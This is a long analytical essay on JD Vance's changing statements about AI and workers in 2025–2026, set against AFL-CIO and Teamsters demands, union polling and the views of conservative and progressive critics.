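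In May 2026 Vance drew on Catholic teaching to talk about work when he praised *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of teaching) from Pope Leo XIV. According to Zeale's *Vance calls Pope Leo's new encyclical very profound*, he said new technology required Catholics to reconsider how they apply old principles to war, human interaction and work. He compared the pope with Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* responded to the Industrial Revolution. It defended private property and rejected socialism, but it also supported workers' associations and held that employers owe workers enough to live on. *Rerum Novarum* therefore treats fair pay as a duty, while Vance had presented it in 2025 as a result of growth.

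Vance spoke for nearly three hours on Joe Rogan's podcast on 15 July, according to Axios' *Vance enters the media lion's den* (2026). According to secondary accounts, he cited *Rerum Novarum* and called for workers to have a say. This went further than the growth argument, in which workers benefit because employers need them, even if nobody consults them. It is unclear whether he meant collective bargaining, consultation by employers or something looser, and he does not appear to have proposed a policy to achieve it.

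Vance's tone on AI became darker that summer, and not only about jobs. In an interview with the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford, he said he saw "spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres.

Vance still did not support a slowdown. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that the industry should slow down to give companies and governments time to identify and reduce the dangers. According to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026), Vance responded that Americans should not be scared. He said the administration had concerns about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but he found it odd that so many leading companies were "begging the government to regulate them".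 He said this felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

He had been making a version of this point since Paris, where he said that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. The suspicion has a sound basis in economics. If every developer must pay for the same expensive audit, the cost is small for a company with billions in revenue but may ruin a new competitor. But a rule can be good even if a company supports it out of self-interest. Vance's objection also has little bearing on rules for employers, because the companies were asking for limits on the development of advanced AI. Slower development could give some workers longer to retrain, which his response, as Sunil reported it, did not address.

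### The Samford speech

On 1 December 2026, four weeks after Republicans lost badly in the midterm elections, Vance spoke at Samford University in Alabama. He was considering a presidential campaign in 2028, and the defeat had damaged his prospects, according to PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026). He told his party to address economic insecurity. He also said that AI could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country", according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a summary of press coverage. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that he also warned AI could create extraordinary inequality of wealth despite its economic benefits.

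This was a substantial change from March 2025, when he had said there was "too much fear" that AI would simply replace jobs. A "wage slave" has a job but depends so heavily on an employer that they have little freedom to refuse its terms, so Vance was now worried about power and ownership as well as unemployment. He also pointed out that many Americans felt they were falling behind while the country had its highest economic growth in years, although the growth argument assumes that growth will fix this.

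His main statistic was that about half of 30-year-olds were married homeowners in the 1960s, compared with 12% today. Most of that decline must have come before AI was in wide use. The figure also reflects both house prices and the age at which people marry, and people now marry later for reasons that have nothing to do with money. It may fairly describe why voters are dissatisfied, but it does not show that AI will make the problem worse.

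Some conservatives objected to the topic of wealth inequality itself. Rothman (2026), in *JD Vance Adopts Democratic Rhetoric on Wealth Inequality*, argued that it is hard to measure consistently and is not always undesirable. He cited research finding that the richest Americans' share of wealth has changed little in three decades once Social Security, the public pension, is counted. He also quoted an argument that the founders of WhatsApp became billionaires by giving more than a billion people a free phone service. This is close to Vance's own position in 2025, that innovation makes people better off. The WhatsApp example shows how consumers can gain from a new technology even if its owners gain far more, but free services don't replace the income that unemployed workers need.

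The economic policies Vance named at Samford were more specific than his warning about AI, but they addressed the cost of living and family finances:

- a cap on credit card interest rates
- a tax credit for people who care for family members
- federal health subsidies paid directly to individuals
- Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children

Some of these could help people whose jobs AI affects. Health subsidies that go directly to individuals, for example, could make it easier to leave a bad employer, since many Americans get their insurance through work. Trump Accounts come closest to addressing the problem of ownership, because they give children a stake in the companies that may profit from AI. But the federal deposit is $1,000 for each eligible newborn, and children generally cannot use the money until they turn 18, so the accounts would not help an adult who loses a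 job in 2027.

On AI itself, Vance asked Congress to protect free speech. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* that he presented such bias as a threat to free expression. According to Semblen's summary, Vance said the creators of nearly every powerful model were "extremely progressive", and that without new legislation the next Democratic president would oversee the worst censorship in American history. He had also raised ideological bias in Paris. At Samford he proposed a law to address it, but no comparable measure on wages, layoffs or workers' influence over the technology.

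## Why unions and other critics see a gap

American unions mostly accept that AI can improve work, but they object that Vance and the administration treat training and economic growth as sufficient. They consider a policy pro-worker only if it gives workers enforceable rights and a say in how their employer uses AI. Other critics doubt Vance's motives or see no policy behind his words, and some conservatives object to his economic populism itself.

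### What unions mean by "pro-worker"

The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, launched its "Workers First Initiative on AI" in October 2025. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight priorities. These demands would change an ordinary workplace most:

- Employers would negotiate with unions over new technology and give proper notice of job cuts.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI would get income support and help finding new work, as well as retraining.
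- A person would review automated decisions about hiring, firing, pay, discipline and schedules, and workers could appeal.
- Employers would have to tell workers what data they collect and obtain their consent.
- Companies whose AI harms workers would face legal liability and large fines.

The federation also wants unions to take part in publicly funded AI research and wants public agencies to negotiate with their staff before adopting AI tools. Its other demands include copyright protection for creative workers and a ban on discriminatory algorithms.

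Some of this is close to what Vance said in Paris. The AFL-CIO wants employers to use AI to "augment" jobs, and it supports registered apprenticeships, which the administration is trying to expand. The two sides disagree about who decides how AI is used at work. If a warehouse's AI scheduling system cut a worker's hours, that worker might get a subsidised course in AI skills under current federal policy. The AFL-CIO's proposals would let the worker find out what data the system used and ask a person to reconsider, and would let the union negotiate limits before the warehouse installed the system.

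Peter Finn, a vice president of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, gives a historical reason for wanting such rights in *AI Policy and Implementation Must Be Worker First*. He draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that workers shared in the gains from new technology when it complemented their work and created new tasks, and did badly when companies used it mainly to eliminate jobs. If they are right, Vance cannot assume that higher productivity will lead to higher pay. But their argument doesn't show that unions are needed to change how companies use technology, since tax policy or a shortage of workers could also do that. Unions also have their own interests. The AFL-CIO wants "union-centered" training programmes, which could bring unions money and members.

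Some employers' representatives use a looser test. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, welcomed it as one that "prioritizes people" (SHRM, 2025). On that view, a policy can be pro-worker if it helps people learn new skills, even if managers still make every decision about AI. This is reasonable if workers can easily find better jobs, but it offers much less to someone who has to stay with their current employer.

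A third possibility is to give the public a share of the profits. In June 2026 Trump repeated the idea that AI companies could give the federal government equity and pass some of the returns on to Americans. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Semafor that this was not really the federation's vision of how the economy should work for working people. She doubted that Trump would carry it out, and her priority was influence over how companies use the technology. Her answer does not address how a dividend could still help the roughly nine in ten American workers who have no union.

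### Reactions to the speech and to later policy

Few unions seem to have responded directly to the Paris speech, and no major American union appears to have published a response. International unions were at the summit, but their best-known statements were about AI in general. The day before Vance guaranteed workers a seat at the table, UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) had called for the same thing. Other unions criticised AI at a "counter-summit" that same day, according to VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025).

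The most detailed direct responses came from commentators. Frazier (2025), in *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, called the focus on workers an important shift but warned that it could become "rhetoric rather than reality". He cited a survey in which 72% of employers did not offer training in new skills to their whole workforce, and research linking greater exposure to AI with longer working hours. He proposed an AI education corps on the scale of the Civilian Conservation Corps, a large public jobs programme of the 1930s. The administration's education order a month later addressed the same problem on a much smaller scale.

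Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank sympathetic to organised labour, was more hopeful. In WORLD's *An America First agenda for AI?*, he understood Vance to be distinguishing good regulation from bad. Littlejohn argued that a pro-worker policy would need regulation to rule out uses of AI that only destroy jobs and encourage uses that build on human skill. This is a serious difficulty for Vance, who promised light regulation and a particular outcome for workers in the same speech. Tax incentives or public investment could partly steer AI towards uses that help workers, though the 2025 tax deductions for investment do not.

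American union leaders distrusted Vance before he took office. When Trump chose him as running mate in July 2024, Shuler said he had opposed the PRO Act, a bill to make it easier to form unions, as a senator. Common Dreams also quoted her as saying he had introduced legislation to let employers bypass unions with "phony corporate-run unions". That history helps explain why the promise of a seat at the table, without specifics, would not impress the AFL-CIO. Vance might count an employee committee set up by management as worker voice, but the federation would see it as a way around collective bargaining.

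The AFL-CIO later criticised the administration's record. At the October 2025 launch, Chrissy Lynch, president of its Massachusetts federation, said Trump and Vance had given technology billionaires a "green light" to trample on working-class families' rights and jobs. Lynch co-chairs a task force of state federations that lobbies for AI rules, and she used the charge in the AFL-CIO announcement to argue for state action. "Green light" is too strong if it means that employers may now break the law, because existing laws on wages, discrimination and organising still apply. It more fairly describes the administration's attempts to stop states from adding protections.

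The AFL-CIO also called the Action Plan a "massive giveaway to Big Tech" in an email to supporters. That description leaves out the plan's retraining for workers. But employment lawyers noticed the same omission as the unions. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025), they pointed out that the plan did not mention discrimination, pay or other legal problems that AI can cause at work.

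Unions have continued to object to federal preemption of state laws. When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft bill in June 2026, organised labour "sharply rebuked" its limits on those laws, according to NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can't Keep Up With AI*. The AFL-CIO now puts much of its effort into state legislatures, so preemption threatens its main alternative to federal law.

### The AFL-CIO's survey

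In May 2026 the AFL-CIO published a survey, *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, to show that workers support its programme. More than nine in ten respondents backed most of the protections the AFL-CIO proposed, and 94% said workers should know if an employer uses AI to monitor them. Only 7% of those with jobs said their employer had told them how or when it did so.

David Binder Research conducted the poll in mid-April. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reported a sample of 1,164 registered voters, including an extra-large group of 364 union members, and a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The pollsters weighted the results, so the extra union members should not by themselves have distorted the totals. But a sample of registered voters includes retirees and excludes unregistered workers, so "voters" describes the respondents better than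 "workers".

The most popular proposal in the survey, with 95% support, was to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues affecting individual workers and their employment. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* reports Shuler as saying at an event that spring that 95% thought AI should not be used for hiring, firing or setting pay. If she meant the same question, she overstated the result. An employer could let AI rank job applicants and have a manager make the final choice, which would satisfy the survey's wording but not Shuler's version.

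The federation said people "overwhelmingly" trust unions on AI, but fewer than half of respondents (38%) rated unions positively, while 12% rated them negatively. Unions still did much better than the Democrats (17% positive), the Republicans (10%) and employers (6%).

A separate poll by the AFL-CIO and Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found lower but still broad support. In The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, 79% of voters wanted meaningful human oversight of AI and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it. None of the reported questions in either poll tested whether people would accept higher prices or slower hiring in return. Business groups get different answers when they choose the questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 National Survey on Unions* (2025) reported strong scepticism about specific union-backed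 proposals, though it did not ask about AI. Together, the polls suggest that voters like the idea of protection from AI at work, but they are much weaker evidence that voters want the AFL-CIO's whole programme.

### Where unions differ

AI has brought construction unions a great deal of work. Data centres made up at least 40% of the hours worked by members of a building trades council in central Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local in the Washington area, according to an Associated Press report carried by Rewind 93.5 in May 2026. The national federation of building trades had record numbers of members and apprentices in 2025. These jobs support Vance's point in Paris that AI would depend on people who work with their hands, though the jobs may last only as long as the building boom.

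The boom has affected what the AFL-CIO is willing to demand. Bernie Sanders and other left-wing politicians want a moratorium on new data centres, and several union leaders joined him in April 2026 to attack "AI oligarchs". But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reported that the federation's leaders made clear at its June convention that they opposed one. In a resolution, delegates told politicians to choose between Big Tech's profits and working people. Their compromise was to support building data centres with union labour, provided that the owners pay their fair share and take care with water and electricity.

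AI is mainly a threat to truck drivers. The Teamsters, who do not belong to the AFL-CIO, want a law requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. Their president, Sean O'Brien, told Congress in July 2025 that driverless vehicles threatened both road safety and good trucking jobs. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the driverless truck company Aurora, rejected the demand in Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025). He said trucking was dangerous and unhealthy work and that drivers could move into dispatch or terminal jobs. Most drivers could find such jobs only if freight grew enormously, because the technology is meant to move goods with fewer people. Urmson also said he was encouraged by supportive comments from Vance.

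The Teamsters have been better at blocking bills than passing them. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, twice vetoed bills to require a human driver in self-driving trucks, and that Colorado's governor vetoed a similar one. But Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that by May 2026 labour groups had helped stop bills favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states.

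Actors and writers also face replacement, but their unions have won protection through contracts. After the 2023 strikes, studios agreed to get actors' consent and pay them for digital copies, and to follow rules on scripts written with AI. In May 2026 the actors' union reached a tentative deal under which studios would use fully synthetic characters only if they bring "unique value" to a production. Studios would have a lot of discretion in deciding what meets that standard. Casino workers in Las Vegas have won six months' notice of new technology, with retraining and severance pay.

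Few other workers have such a strong bargaining position. In grocery shops, AI can reduce paid hours without eliminating any particular job. The union at 110 Kroger supermarkets around Dallas told NOTUS that its membership had fallen from 12,800 in 2018 to 8,900, and that members now work three million fewer hours. The union blames software that matches staffing to shoppers' movements, though online shopping and self-checkout may also have contributed.

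The teachers' union accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers in AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, still wants legislation. She told Bloomberg Government that without it, unions have to win protections "contract by contract, court by court".

Some union leaders have praised Trump, but not for his AI policy. According to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026), O'Brien spoke at the 2024 Republican convention and has since endorsed parts of Trump's economic agenda. But he opposed the 2025 attempt to ban state AI rules, calling it a "give-away to Big Tech companies" in a letter quoted by the Dallas Express. In NABTU's *Blue-Collar Construction Workers and Their Families Need Your Help, Mr. President* (2025), the building trades' president, Sean McGarvey, praised Trump as a builder but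 asked him to stop officials from cancelling construction projects. No prominent union leader appears to have endorsed Vance's AI promises.

### Elections, missing policy and populism

Several commentators think Vance's language about workers and AI is mainly preparation for the 2028 presidential election. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, an analysis in the left-leaning magazine Salon, Galbraith (2026) called Vance's partial scepticism about AI an "act" that other Republicans could copy to move beyond Trumpism. In *Behind Vance's new pivot*, Norman (2026) described Vance's economic populism as the groundwork for a rebranding. Writers on the right also see a campaign. After Vance warned of "wage slaves" in his Samford speech, Spiering (2026) wrote in *Vance Fires the First Shot in the War for the '28 Nomination* that Vance seemed to be signalling a presidential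 bid.

They are probably right that Vance is thinking about the 2028 election, but that does not make his promises insincere. He made them in Paris nearly four years before that election, and politicians often keep promises they made to win votes. Even Rothman, one of his harshest conservative critics, gave him "credit for honesty" because he had long been open about liking big government, including a higher minimum wage and action against large companies.

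The second objection is easier to test. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his ideas would translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine that no country seemed to have "a thought-out plan" for AI's effects on the workforce. Nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate or how soon, so Persily's point is a fair defence against the charge that Vance lacks a complete plan. But it does little to justify having so few smaller measures, because a government can require notice of AI monitoring or put a union representative on a task force without forecasting unemployment in 2035.

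Another Republican, Senator Josh Hawley, has been more specific, backing pro-worker language with legislative proposals. He told the Teamsters in June 2026 that workers need "rights over AI in the workplace" and supported their demand for a law to stop self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers. He is also promoting a bill, passed by the House the week before he spoke, to stop employers from delaying a new union's first contract.

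Conservative critics make the opposite objection. McGillis argued in National Review that Vance would take the party further towards state control of the economy just as voters were rejecting it. He noted that inflation was above 3.5% and that inflation-adjusted wages had fallen over the previous 18 months. He proposed trusting markets to raise living standards instead. Rothman added that Vance would struggle to argue for federal action on inequality after serving in an administration that had abandoned Biden-era efforts to reduce it.

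This is a stronger case against tariffs than against rights at work, because a tariff raises import prices for everyone, while requiring employers to disclose AI monitoring costs very little. The midterm results don't settle the matter, since voters who were angry about prices may still want protection from AI. But the objection does leave Vance with something to explain. If he trusts markets to pass AI's gains on to workers, as he did in March 2025, why does he now expect AI to increase inequality?

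### Costs, responsibility and time

The administration's best reply to the unions is that state rules could reduce employment. The argument is strongest against rules that require a company to employ someone. If every driverless truck must carry a licensed driver, the company pays for both the technology and the driver. Freight would cost more, and businesses that rely on it might hire fewer people. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, also disputed the safety argument, noting that none of the 20 collisions involving automated driving that Aurora had reported since 2021 injured anyone. But Aurora had used human observers for most of that period, so the record does not show how safe the trucks are without them.

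Some conservatives would accept the extra cost. City Journal supports driverless trucks, but it cited the family scholar Brad Wilcox, who worries that they would eliminate a job that lets people without degrees support a family. The cost argument is weaker against rules requiring notice, appeals and human review, because these rules don't stop a company from automating. Both sides are partly guessing about how many jobs state AI rules have eliminated or saved, because there appears to be no good estimate.

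Vance's defenders can also say that a vice president does not set policy alone. Trump signed the orders on state AI laws and federal bargaining, and Vance could not have overruled him. This is a good reply to anyone who blames Vance personally for each decision, but it does not excuse the administration, because in Paris Vance said "we" and spoke on its behalf. The defence may also be awkward for Vance to use, because it would require him to say which decisions he had opposed. *How JD Vance Plans to Distance Himself From Trump* (Klein, 2026) described an effort to stand apart from the president without openly criticising him.

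The last reply is that less than two years is too short to judge. This is mostly true for jobs and pay. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the labour market monthly, had found its measures of AI's effects to be flat or within their historical ranges. Unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, close to its level before the pandemic. These figures do not support union warnings that mass displacement has begun, but they also don't show that workers are sharing in AI's gains.

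Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for not keeping the promises that depended only on the government. The administration could have consulted unions on the Action Plan in 2025 or named a union representative to its task force in October 2026 without waiting to see how AI affected wages.
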